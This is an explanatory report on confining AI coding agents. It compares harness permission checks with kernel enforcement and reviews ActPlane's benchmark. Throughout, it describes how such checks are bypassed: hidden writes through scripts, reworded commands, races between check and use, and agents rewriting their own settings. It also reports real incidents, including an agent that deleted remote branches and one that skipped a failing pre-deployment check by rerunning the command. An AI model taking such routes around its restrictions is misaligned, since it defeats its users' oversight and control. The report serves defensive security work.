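# Enforcing restrictions on AI agents: checks in the application and write denial by the operating system

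## Agent restrictions, system calls and the operating system kernel

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called a harness, runs in a loop so that the model can act on a computer as well as answer questions. The model produces only text. The harness reads that text, carries out any actions requested in it and feeds the results back to the model. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two prominent harnesses for programming.

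Restricting an agent means preventing some of the actions it could otherwise take, such as changing files outside its project. The harness can enforce such a rule in its own code, and so can the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives every program its access to files, memory and network connections. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on confining coding agents on macOS, classifies agents as untrusted components. A long-standing recommendation in systems security is to run such components in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access. *SideKernel* also reports, based only on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox.

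### The shop example

Ana is a developer. She keeps the code of a web shop in `/home/ana/shop` and lets an agent work on it. Her rule concerns writing, which here includes creating, changing, renaming and deleting files:

| Location | May the agent write? | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop` | Yes, apart from the next two rows | The project |
| `/home/ana/shop/.agent/` | No | The agent's own settings |
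| `/home/ana/shop/.git/hooks` | No | Scripts that Git, the version-control program, runs by itself at events such as a commit |
| Anywhere else in `/home/ana` | No | Ana's other files |

The project directory is the agent's workspace. The settings and hooks are protected paths, which means they lie inside the workspace but the agent must not change them. Write denial is when the kernel blocks a write to a protected path.

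Ana's rule follows common advice. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by a team that attacks such systems to find their weaknesses, lists two parts of the rule among its mandatory controls, blocking writes outside the workspace and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. Both are needed because some files are later run as commands. Ana's shell runs its startup file whenever she opens a terminal, and Git runs a hook when she commits. Both run without the agent, so its restrictions don't apply. The settings directory may also hold the list of commands that the harness permits, so an agent that can write there could expand its own permissions. NVIDIA says the agent should not be able to edit these files even with the user's approval, and that users should make any changes by hand.

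### From tool call to system call

Suppose Ana asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to take an action such as editing a file or running a command. In this case, the request is to run the project's test command.

The harness can check a request against a rule before acting on it. This application-level check may be a fixed list of permitted commands, a question to Ana, or a second model that judges the action. Anthropic has moved towards using a second model. In August 2026 it announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on several subscription plans would pass tool calls to a classifier instead of asking the user. In the company's supporting study, 1,053 paid testers each met one dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the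 time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, but a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts is plainly a weak check, and the classifier is a better one, though it still let some dangerous commands through.

If the request passes, the harness has the kernel start a process. A process is a running program with its own memory and a kernel record that includes the user account it runs under. The new process is typically a shell, which starts the test runner, which may start a compiler, a database and a dozen helper scripts. These processes form a process tree, and none of them has to go through the harness again.

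A process has no direct access to the disk, so to write a file it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To open the file for writing, the process passes the kernel a path and the kind of access it needs. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the process may have that access, and returns either a handle for the open file or an error. Enforcing a rule at this check is called kernel-level enforcement. The process's output then goes back through the shell to the harness, which passes it to the model as text.

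Software can therefore test a rule in two places. The harness can test it before carrying out the tool call, and the kernel can test it when a process makes a system call. The harness has the conversation and the wording of the request, so its check can consider what Ana asked for. The kernel has the process, path and operation but not the purpose, though it receives the system call whichever program made it. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Git commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The harness receives a request to run the script, and only the system underneath handles the commit. Much of what runs below the tool call is also code that nobody has read. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, lists shell commands proposed by the model, scripts from package registries and build steps among the things agents routinely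 execute without human review.

When a tool call edits a file, the harness often makes the system calls from its own process instead of starting a new one. A kernel rule that applies only to commands the harness starts would leave those edits to the application-level check.

Many projects also put rules in a third location, the instruction files that the model reads at the start of a session. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements from such files in 64 popular code repositories and found that 64% of the statements required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. A rule in an instruction file makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model may not follow it, and no software checks the agent's actions against it.

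### Whose rights the agent has

The kernel already checks every attempt to open a file, agent or no agent. Why is that not enough for Ana?

The ordinary check uses user accounts and file permissions. A user account is an identity, in practice a number, that the kernel attaches to each process. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, each file has an owner, and its permissions specify whether the owner, the members of a group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. When a process tries to write to a file, the kernel checks the process's account against the file's permissions. A new process normally runs under the same account as the process that started it.

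The agent's test command and everything it starts therefore run as `ana`. NVIDIA describes coding agents as running tools with the same permissions and entitlements as the user. The kernel does not distinguish between Ana saving a file in her editor and a script three levels below the agent overwriting her shell's startup file.

Ana also cannot fix this by tightening the permissions on her own files. File permissions are a form of discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who can access it. If Ana removes her own write permission from `.git/hooks`, any process that runs as `ana` can restore it, because the kernel treats that process as the owner. Running the agent under a separate account would let the kernel distinguish it from Ana. NVIDIA recommends this where possible, but Ana would then have to arrange for the two accounts to share a project directory.

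Mandatory access control takes decisions about access to a file away from the file's owner. In its classic form, an administrator writes a policy for the whole machine, the kernel applies it to every process the policy covers, and neither the process nor the user who started it can remove the restrictions. The idea developed around military systems, where a person with access to a secret file must not be free to pass it on. SELinux and AppArmor provide this kind of control on ordinary Linux machines. The kernel applies the mandatory policy together with file permissions, so a write that the permissions allow still fails if the policy forbids it.

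### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging an access check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force. Anderson considered a single computer serving people with different security clearances, some of whom wrote their own programs. The systems then on sale had access controls, but their designers had assumed a friendly environment and intended the controls "to contain accidents or errors." Anderson instead assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the controls.

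The report proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of authorised kinds of access. One can draw the list as a matrix, which the report takes from a paper of the same year by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell holds the permitted operations. Ana's rule is one row of such a matrix, for the agent's process tree, with "write" in only some of the columns.

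Security texts now usually give the reference monitor four properties:

- *Always invoked.* The check runs on every access, with no group of programs exempt.
- *Impossible to bypass.* No other route leads to the same object without the check.
- *Tamper-proof.* The programs under the check cannot alter it or its rules.
- *Small enough to verify.* People can analyse and test the mechanism completely.

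Anderson's own list of three requirements omits the second of these, but the idea appears a page later in the report, as a call for proof that nobody can circumvent the mechanism.

The report applies the standard to a machine of its day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because the operating system did much of its work for users with the confinement switched off. Anderson argued that the operating system itself could not meet the standard either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

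That second objection is stronger today. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has verified it in Anderson's sense. Enforcing agent restrictions in the kernel still comes much closer to his standard than a check in the harness does, because ordinary processes cannot open a file without a system call or rewrite the kernel's rules. But it only approximates the standard, and a flaw in the kernel can defeat it.

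Agent software repeats the mistake of the HIS 635. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox works only if it mediates all relevant effects. The paper's example is IronClaw, an agent system that runs a tool inside a confined runtime when the agent calls it directly. It does not do so when the call goes through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents over a standard protocol.

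### A restriction that a process imposes on itself

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, differs from classic mandatory access control in who sets the rules. According to *Landlock*, the kernel's guide for programmers (Salaün, 2026), any process can restrict itself, even one without administrative rights. The process defines rules that allow certain actions in certain directories, then passes them to the kernel to enforce. From then on, the kernel applies the rules to that process and to any processes it starts later. The process can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

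Landlock does not involve an administrator. But once a restriction is in force, the kernel applies it and the agent's process cannot lift it, just as with an administrator's policy. So for the purposes of this report, it is fair to count Landlock as mandatory access control.

Any process can be allowed to use Landlock because it only takes rights away. An attacker may already control the process that requests a restriction, as Salaün (2026) notes in *Landlock LSM*, so the feature has to be safe even when an attacker uses it. A Landlock rule never grants access that file permissions or another control would refuse.

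This lets Ana restrict her agent on a machine she does not administer, but a program she trusts has to apply the restriction before starting the agent. Zheng and colleagues build their own system on the same principle and call the trust boundary "temporal". A rule loaded before the agent starts binds it, whereas rules the agent later writes for itself only help an agent that cooperates. The weakness is that Ana can start a later session without the trusted program, and the agent then runs with all her rights. An administrator who wants to rule this out needs a policy of the classic kind.

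### Three sources of unwanted action

How strong a restriction must be depends on why the agent attempts the forbidden write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes: the agent goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, it follows planted instructions, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The first two can be treated as one case when setting up a restriction, because in neither is anyone trying to defeat the rule.

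That case is the agent's mistake. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. In Ana's home directory, the mistake might be a clean-up command applied one directory too high. A rule on the ordinary routes stops most of these mistakes, but an agent may still go around an obstacle without ill intent. In one of Anthropic's cases, a check failed before a deployment, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the check.

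The second source is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a repository. The model receives Ana's request and the planted text as one stream of text and may act on either. If it acts on the planted text, an outsider is choosing its actions and can tailor them to common harnesses. NVIDIA reports that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one, so the rule has to hold on every route to the file.

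Recent models resist planted text better. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in a test commissioned by Anthropic. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three of its models with the classifier on. 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and an attacker who prepares for the current one may do better, so Ana would be unwise to rely on the model's resistance to enforce her rule.

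The third source is an agent that works against the restriction. Unlike the writer of a planted text, who usually has to prepare everything in advance, the agent can read each refusal, write a program and try another route for as long as the session lasts. It is very nearly Anderson's malicious user, who has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs, and defending against it requires all the properties of a reference monitor. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the rules or the program that applies them.

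Whether a block holds depends on how hard the agent tries to get around it, although Anthropic is right that the response, blocking the action, is the same in all four of its cases. The company tuned its classifier for overreach and honest mistakes, the cases it had examples of, and in its first published results the classifier still missed 17% of 52 real instances of overreach. A setting in the harness that forbids writes to `.git/hooks` would probably protect Ana from most accidents. To protect against planted instructions, the setting must also apply to every process the agent starts. If the agent might try to remove the rule, it must be unable to write to the file that contains the setting, which is why `.agent/` has its own row in the table.

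## Why checks inside the agent process can be bypassed

Ana could put her whole rule into the harness's settings, allowing edits in `/home/ana/shop` but not in `.agent/`, `.git/hooks` or anywhere else in her home directory. The harness would then check every tool call against the rule before carrying it out. This would stop many accidents, but the check can miss a forbidden write because the write may not appear in the request, the wording of a command may obscure it, the file may change after the check, or the agent may be able to alter the check itself.

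### The request does not show what a program will write

Suppose the agent asks to run `npm test`, the shop's test command. The harness finds it on the list of permitted commands and starts it. One of the test files contains a line that writes to `.git/hooks`. The agent may have added this line because it misunderstood where a file belongs or because it followed a planted instruction. The harness checked only the request, which didn't mention hooks. A process several levels down makes the write later, and the harness doesn't check it. The harness therefore doesn't meet the requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

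Claude Code users can write deny rules for particular paths. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, these rules apply to the harness's own file tools and to some shell commands, because the harness recognises programs such as `cat`, `sed` and `tee` and works out which files the command names. The rules do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the same distinction with a rule that stops the agent's file-reading tool from reading a user's keys but does not stop a shell command from printing them.

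In a simple case, the harness could read the script first, and a classifier might notice the suspicious line. But a test command loads a test runner, which loads configuration files and dozens of packages, some of them compiled programs. What they write can depend on data that exists only once they are running. A check that finishes before the program starts would have to predict these writes, and no general method for doing so exists. Enforcement is easier in the kernel, which can wait until a process tries to open a file in `.git/hooks` for writing.

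### The wording of a command differs from its effect

Ana might respond by refusing any command that contains the text `.git/hooks` or starts with `rm`, the usual program for deleting files. But a command can reach the hooks directory without that text by using a relative path or a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path. Many programs other than `rm` can also delete a file. Ana's rules therefore don't meet the requirement that a reference monitor be impossible to bypass.

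Anthropic states in its documentation that a rule for shell commands matches the text the model wrote, so it catches the form the model usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push written another way.

Claude Code narrows the gap by splitting a compound command into its parts, including parts nested inside a loop, and applying deny rules to each. Before comparing a command with a rule, it strips off wrappers such as `timeout`, which run another command. It asks the user about any command that it cannot parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. These checks help against an agent's mistakes, but they also amount to a second, partial implementation of the shell's grammar, which has to agree with the real shell in every case that matters. A reference monitor should be small enough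 to verify, and each special case makes this code larger.

Rules that deny commands tend to miss some cases, because their author has to think of every form a command can take, and rules that allow commands tend to permit too much, because many programs run other programs. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows any command beginning with `devbox run`. Devbox runs commands inside a project's development environment, so the rule also permits a command that deletes the whole project.

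A rule that names a program can be bypassed even when the kernel enforces it. ActPlane enforces its rules in the Linux kernel, and some of them name programs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom Git client would escape a rule written for `git`, although the kernel would still register the client's file writes and network connections. Ana's rule should therefore name the file and the operation, not the program. "No process started by the agent may write below `/home/ana/shop/.git/hooks`" covers every program the agent could use to write there, including ones nobody has thought of. NVIDIA likewise considers lists of commands redundant once the operating system restricts the resources themselves. It would keep the lists only as a second layer in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

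### A second record of the kernel's state goes wrong

Security researchers tried a much stronger kind of check outside the kernel more than twenty years ago. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) reviews several rounds of work on Janus, a sandbox for Unix programs, and MIT's 2025 lecture *System call interposition* still covers the paper. In Janus, a small kernel module paused a process whenever it made a sensitive system call. An ordinary program outside the kernel then looked up the policy and told the module whether to allow the call. Child processes inherited their parents' policy.

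Unlike the harness, Janus could therefore check what scripts did. If a test three levels down tried to open a file, Janus intercepted that call like any other. The problem was that the deciding program had to interpret the call using its own record of what the kernel was doing.

One policy let a program accept connections on a certain port over one network protocol but not another. Janus recorded the protocol when the program created a connection endpoint and relied on that record later. Its developers had overlooked a system call that can make the endpoint's identifying number refer to a different endpoint. A malicious program could use this call to make the record wrong, and Janus would then let it accept connections that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and several other people read it, but the error went unnoticed for years until a rewrite exposed it. The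 fix was to get the protocol from the kernel at every check.

File names caused similar trouble. The kernel resolves a path to a file by following links and using the process's current directory and root directory, which can differ between processes. Janus at first resolved paths itself and got some cases wrong. Garfinkel then had the module call the kernel's own function on behalf of the monitored process, which also made the policy program several hundred lines shorter. He advises other developers to avoid copying the operating system's state or functions at all.

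Like Janus in its early form, a harness that compares paths relies on application code reaching the same answer as the kernel about which file a path leads to. To handle links, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. This policy is sound, but it does not remove the reliance on application code agreeing with the kernel.

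### The file can change after the check

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the harness acts on it. Suppose the harness receives a request to edit `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt`, finds an ordinary file inside the workspace and approves the edit. If a process that the agent left running can redirect the path before the harness opens the file, the harness writes to a different file, perhaps one elsewhere in Ana's home directory. Programmers call this a race between time of check and time of use. This access also goes unchecked, because the harness checked a different file from the one it changed.

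Garfinkel found several forms of this fault in Janus. In each, one program grants permission and the kernel carries out the operation later. In between, another process can change a link's target or move a directory. A process that shares memory with the caller can alter the path in its system call. If two threads share a current directory, one can change it while the other's request is waiting.

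Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) advises developers to resolve links before validating a path, because a link inside an authorised folder can lead out of it. The advice is right, but Garfinkel's experience shows that it is not enough when another process can change the resolved path before the software uses it.

The Janus work also shows how hard it is to solve the problem with bans. Garfinkel describes three bans on symbolic links, each stricter than the one before. The first did not cover existing links, the second did not cover the renaming of whole directories, and the third protected only the last part of a path. He concluded that no ban of this type offered a general solution. The developers did find a good solution for changes to a call's arguments. They copied the arguments into kernel memory before the policy program examined them. This copying took up about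 a quarter of the kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines in all. Multithreaded programs remained an unsolved problem, and Janus did not support them.

Garfinkel suggested that a modest amount of extra kernel code could remove the file races. He also pointed to the forthcoming Linux Security Modules, a set of points in the kernel where access rules can be attached. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock all use these points today. The kernel applies the rules when it is already handling the file it is about to open, so another process has no time to substitute a different file.

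Running a check inside the kernel does not guarantee that it is secure. In *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, Dileo (2021) draws on a couple of years of auditing tools that observe system calls from within the kernel and describes an insecure coding pattern that many of them share. The timing of the kernel's response also matters. ActPlane can refuse a system call before it takes effect or kill the process afterwards. Killing the process may stop an attacker from trying anything else, but it is too late for Ana's hooks because the file may already have changed.

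When a Claude Code tool opens an approved file for editing, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the check. This makes it harder to redirect the path after the check, but it doesn't protect files that a test script opens.

The same fault can occur without a race. When Ana first approves `npm test`, she can choose not to be asked again, and Claude Code then permits the command in all later sessions in that repository. Her approval applies to the command's name, and since editing the tests is part of the agent's job, next week the same command may run code that she has never considered. The consequences are worse for commands that a user exempts from the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation on sandboxing warns that if the exemption covers a script in the working directory, the agent can write that script and then run it with the user's full access. Checking faster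 would not help, since weeks can pass between approval and use, but restricting whatever code `npm test` runs would help.

### The agent can reach the check and its settings

The agent's commands may also be able to change the check itself. The check's settings and the harness program are stored in files, and the commands run under the account `ana`. If Ana installed the harness in her home directory, a test script can overwrite all of these files, so the check is not tamper-proof.

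The location of the settings makes these checks easier to bypass. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the harness records the permission in a settings file inside the repository, where the agent is normally allowed to write. A command with write access to such files could grant itself permissions or, as Anthropic explains, add a hook or an MCP server that the harness would later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to these files, even though they are in a writable directory.

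An extension can also change the outcome of a check. Claude Code accepts add-ons called mods, some of which take part in its permission decisions. On a machine with no organisation-managed settings and no organisation login, a mod can approve a tool call that one of the user's deny rules would block. This is intended, since users choose to install mods, but it means that Ana's deny rules are only as safe as the files from which the harness loads its mods.

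Settings may even arrive with the project, which lets someone with no access to the developer's computer write part of the harness's configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a repository contained a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read this file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by having Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before using project settings.

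An older design placed the check inside the process it was meant to restrict. *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) discusses tools that replaced the library functions through which Unix programs usually make system calls. The method was fast and easy to build, but a program could bypass the check by calling the kernel directly, so Jain and Sekar rejected the method for security purposes. A harness would have the same weakness if it ran the model's code in its own process and relied on modified file functions to restrict that code.

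The harness may also control whether the kernel's restriction applies. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs under that restriction. Anthropic notes that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command run without any sandbox. In the company's usage data, people approved about 93% of permission prompts, so tired approvals are likely. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and if an existing rule allows the command, the second attempt runs without a prompt. Users can switch these retries off, and Ana should, because while they are available her kernel-level rule depends on an application-level check.

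### ActPlane's benchmark

In June 2026 Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark that compares checks on tool calls with ActPlane, their own kernel-level system. ActPlane attaches labels to the agent's processes and to the files they touch, and passes the labels on when one process starts another or writes something that another reads. It can therefore trace an action back to the agent even when the agent ran it through several scripts.

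The benchmark uses 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 code repositories. Twenty rules concern a single event, such as deleting a file in a certain directory. The other 18 concern several events, such as running the tests before a commit. For each rule, a Codex agent with the model GPT-5.5 wrote five traces, which are scripted stretches of coding work with prompts, file edits and shell commands. Two of the five obey the rule, though they come close to breaking it or look as if they did. The remaining three break it by different routes:

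- In a *direct* violation, the tool call itself performs the forbidden operation.
- In a *script* violation, the agent writes a script in one step and runs it in another.
- In a *hidden* violation, the operation sits in an auxiliary file behind a command that looks harmless.

This gives 190 traces, 114 with violations and 76 compliant. The agent that wrote them had no access to the systems under test. The researchers replayed each trace, then let an agent continue for up to five more tool calls to see how it reacted.

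Three of the five systems check tool calls. Prompt-filter asks a language model whether to allow each call. Tool-regex looks for patterns in the text, as the command rules in Claude Code and Codex do. FIDES, an earlier research system, tracks which data has influenced each call. The other two systems are versions of ActPlane. One explains each violation to the agent, and the other, ActPlane-opaque, does not.

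The tool-level systems detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and the full version of ActPlane detected 77.2%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane did better on scripts, and its lead was largest on hidden violations, of which the tool-level systems caught almost none. This would be expected if the harness receives only a harmless-looking request.

The totals depend heavily on the mix of traces. Each route accounts for a third of the violations, so a system that caught every direct violation and no others would detect 33%. The benchmark shows that tool-level checks fail on indirect routes, but it does not measure how often agents take those routes in ordinary work.

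ActPlane missed violations largely because some of its rules were too narrow. Another agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, had translated the rules from natural language into the form each system needs. After one round of revision, ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7%. But the agent revised the rules using evidence from the missed traces, and the researchers then reran those same traces. The higher rate therefore measures how easily someone can repair a rule after a failure, and is weak evidence of how well ActPlane would detect new violations.

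The main result is a separate measure, the decision compliance rate, which is the share of all traces that end correctly. A trace that follows the rule ends correctly if the system does not intervene, while one that breaks the rule ends correctly only if the system intervenes and the agent, now aware of the problem, moves towards obeying the rule.

| System | Decision compliance rate | Violations resolved, of 114 | Wrongful interventions, of 76 |
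|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Tool-regex | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane-opaque | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. ActPlane's developers built the benchmark to test indirect routes, where they expected the competing systems to fail. An agent wrote the traces, and a language model judged the outcomes after being told which traces were violations and whether the system had intervened. In the main run, Qwen3.6-27B was both the judge and the agent under test. The researchers reviewed the judgments that the model had flagged for a second look, along with 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. In a second run with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in both roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and still ranked first. The most credible finding is that tool-level checks fail on hidden violations,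 since this follows from where those checks sit.

### Denials with and without an explanation

Both versions of ActPlane use the same kernel engine and detected almost the same share of violations, 75.4% without explanations and 77.2% with them. With explanations, 97.7% of detections led the agent to comply (86 of 88 traces), compared with only 31.4% without them (27 of 86).

The headline score depends on both whether the system catches a violation and whether the agent then changes course. ActPlane-opaque resolved fewer violations than any of the tool-level systems, although it detected about twice as many as they did. It still came second overall because it disturbed only one of the compliant traces. The score therefore badly understates how well the bare kernel engine intercepts violations.

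ActPlane gives the agent short explanations, such as that a commit was blocked because the tests have not run, and that it should run `npm test` first. An ordinary sandbox returns a generic permission error, so the agent has to guess the reason. Programs had the same problem long before agents existed. Garfinkel mentions a Solaris interface that could report a refused call only as an interrupted one, which led some programs to retry the call over and over.

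The compliance figures do not measure how many forbidden actions went through. An ActPlane rule can block an operation, kill the process or just notify the agent. The 38 rules come from a larger set of 607 policies, in which 66% of the clauses only notify. A notification has no effect once its text is removed, so some of the bare engine's poor results may reflect missing notifications rather than an agent that ignored a denial.

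Explanations also came with more false alarms. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 compliant traces, compared with one for the opaque version. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to translated rules that were too broad. The judge's instructions probably contribute to the difference, because they require it to count any warning on a compliant trace as an error. An overly broad rule therefore lowers the score as soon as its warning becomes visible.

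For Ana, blocking the write matters more than explaining the refusal to the agent. If the kernel refuses a write to `.git/hooks`, her hooks stay unchanged even if the agent gets no explanation. The explanation affects whether the agent then finishes its task in a permitted way or spends the rest of the session looking for a way around the block. The harness can supply the explanation when the kernel's error doesn't include one. Claude Code already does this for network connections by adding the blocked host's name to the result the model receives.

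## Dividing a policy between the application and the kernel

The kernel can apply Ana's rule about `.git/hooks` to every process the agent starts. But Ana also has rules about code style, tests, customer data and when the agent should ask her, and the kernel cannot check all of these. She has to decide whether the application or the kernel should enforce each rule.

### What application-level checks can do

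Suppose Ana asks the agent to compress the shop's product photos and the agent deletes them. The system calls would be the same if she had asked for the deletion. The harness has her request, so a check there can compare the action with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from companies and universities, gives the example of a web browser. The kernel can restrict which files the browser writes, but only the browser can control which cookies it sends to a website.

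The harness can also check the text of an edit before saving it. If Ana forbids code that writes card numbers to a log, the harness can pass the edit to a second model or to a linter, a program that checks source code against rules. Landlock can't enforce this restriction because its rules limit where a process may write, regardless of the contents.

Ana has to make some decisions herself. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* separates what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval, and Codex has a setting for each. Firm limits on access reduce the need for approval. Anthropic lets Claude Code run most sandboxed commands without a prompt because the operating system already limits them, but the harness still prompts for `git push` if a rule requires approval. Ana then gets fewer prompts, mostly about actions she has singled out.

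The harness can also explain a refusal, and agents in the ActPlane benchmark were far more likely to comply when given an explanation. *Permission Denied* (2026) measures how operating-system restrictions affect coding agents that aren't told about them. These agents encounter each restriction as an ordinary failure, such as a read-only directory.

Many of these checks depend on a person's or a model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as a reference monitor because no formal specification defines which actions the model should allow, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy. An application-level check therefore best suits rules where Ana can tolerate an occasional miss, or where a kernel rule limits the damage.

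### The rules that projects write down

How much of a typical policy could the kernel enforce? The best available evidence is the study of instruction files by Zheng and colleagues. Of the 2,116 statements from 64 repositories, 1,361 were policies, or rules about what the agent does. The researchers sorted the policies by what a check would need:

| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
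|---|---|---|
| Only the model's reasoning, messages or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` (two JavaScript keywords) |
| One system event, such as a command or file access | 29% | Never push directly to `main` |
| A record of earlier events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

ActPlane aims to enforce the 607 policies in the last two rows, which make up 45% of the total. Zheng and colleagues leave rules about file contents to linters and similar tools. Rules that depend on earlier events are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories have at least one.

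These shares are rough. The sample favours popular projects that build AI agents, and their developers may write unusual instruction files. AI agents also extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed 100 of them.

Software can't enforce a rule until someone fills in the details. For example, the kernel can't enforce "run all the tests" until the rule specifies a command. Zheng and colleagues found that 73.6% of the 1,127 policies outside the first row lacked such details. Of the 1,127, 64.2% needed facts about the project and 9.4% needed facts about the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. The study's figures imply that the problem is worse among the 607 rules the kernel could enforce, about 87% of which are incomplete.

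A vendor therefore cannot supply one fixed set of rules that covers most of what projects want. But few of the rules need to change while the agent is working. "Never modify upstream source code" becomes enforceable once someone names the directory that holds the upstream code. Ana can do that before the session, and the rule stays correct until she moves the directory. About nine in ten of the 1,127 policies are complete as written or need only project facts like this one.

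Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent should write the rules, because it already reads the repository and the request. In their test, this cost about three cents per policy. Because the rules restrict the agent itself, ActPlane lets it add rules but never weaken the ones that were in force before it started.

### Fixed rules and run-time decisions

*Sandlock* divides rules by when the information needed for a decision becomes available. It gives the kernel the rules that can be settled before the program starts, such as which directories are writable. It uses Landlock for files, network ports and some communication between processes. It uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls, for the system calls that it always blocks.

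Other decisions depend on a value that exists only at run time, such as the address a process is trying to reach. Sandlock sends these to a supervisor, a small trusted program outside the restricted process. The kernel holds the system call while the supervisor decides. If neither layer can decide reliably, Sandlock fails closed, meaning it refuses the operation.

The kernel can enforce all of Ana's write rules directly, because she knows the paths in advance. Rules that limit connections to certain hosts, or that change during the work, need the supervisor. For example, `npm install` needs the network and write access to the directory for downloaded packages, but the tests that follow may need neither. The supervisor can detect when the test runner starts and tighten the restrictions for the rest of the run.

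This arrangement resembles Janus, where a program outside the kernel also checked system calls, and it could have the same race between check and use. A seccomp filter on its own avoids the race. The Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* page explains that a filter cannot follow pointers, references to places in a process's memory, and examines only the values passed directly in the call. But a process passes a file path as a pointer, so the filter cannot check the path.

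Linux therefore has a second mechanism, seccomp notification, which pauses the call and lets a supervisor read the memory. If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. According to the Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page, the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about the call, and continuing a call is safe only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block a dangerous version of it.

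Sandlock handles the problem differently for each type of value:

- *File paths.* Landlock enforces the path rules inside the kernel. The supervisor's policy code never receives a path to judge, so there is no earlier check for another process to invalidate.
- *Network addresses.* The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the process's socket (its connection endpoint). It never lets the original call continue, so later changes to the process's memory have no effect.
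- *Command arguments.* Before reading the arguments of a new program, the supervisor stops every thread and process that could alter them. If it cannot do so, it refuses to start the program.

The method for network addresses uses the same principle as the later version of Janus, which copied a call's arguments before examining them. Stopping other processes is harder to get right, because the supervisor has to find every process that shares the memory. A mistake in that step would do limited damage, since Sandlock does not rely on command arguments to contain a program. Even if the supervisor misread a command, Landlock would still refuse a write to `.git/hooks`.

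Ana should still leave as few decisions as possible to the supervisor. Each one depends on code outside the kernel that she has to trust, and there is no benefit to sending a rule about fixed paths through the supervisor.

### Effects instead of command names

A rule based on a command name is still weak when the kernel enforces it. For example, a custom Git client can escape an ActPlane rule for `git`. *Sandlock* acknowledges the same weakness in its own inspection of arguments, because hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. It describes the arguments as a signal and "not a containment boundary".

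A signal can still be useful. In the paper's sample policy, the supervisor flags a command that mentions the download tool `curl` but lets it run. A separate step enforces the restriction by removing network access. An agent that uses another download tool avoids the flag, so a firm network restriction must not depend on the command's name.

Many of projects' rules are about commands. When an agent translated all 607 enforceable policies for ActPlane, about 60% of the checks applied to starting a program, 37% to writing files and less than 1% to network connections. So 45% of policies are enforceable in the study's sense, but a smaller share would stop an agent that tries other ways to do what a policy forbids. The others help when an agent forgets or misunderstands an instruction.

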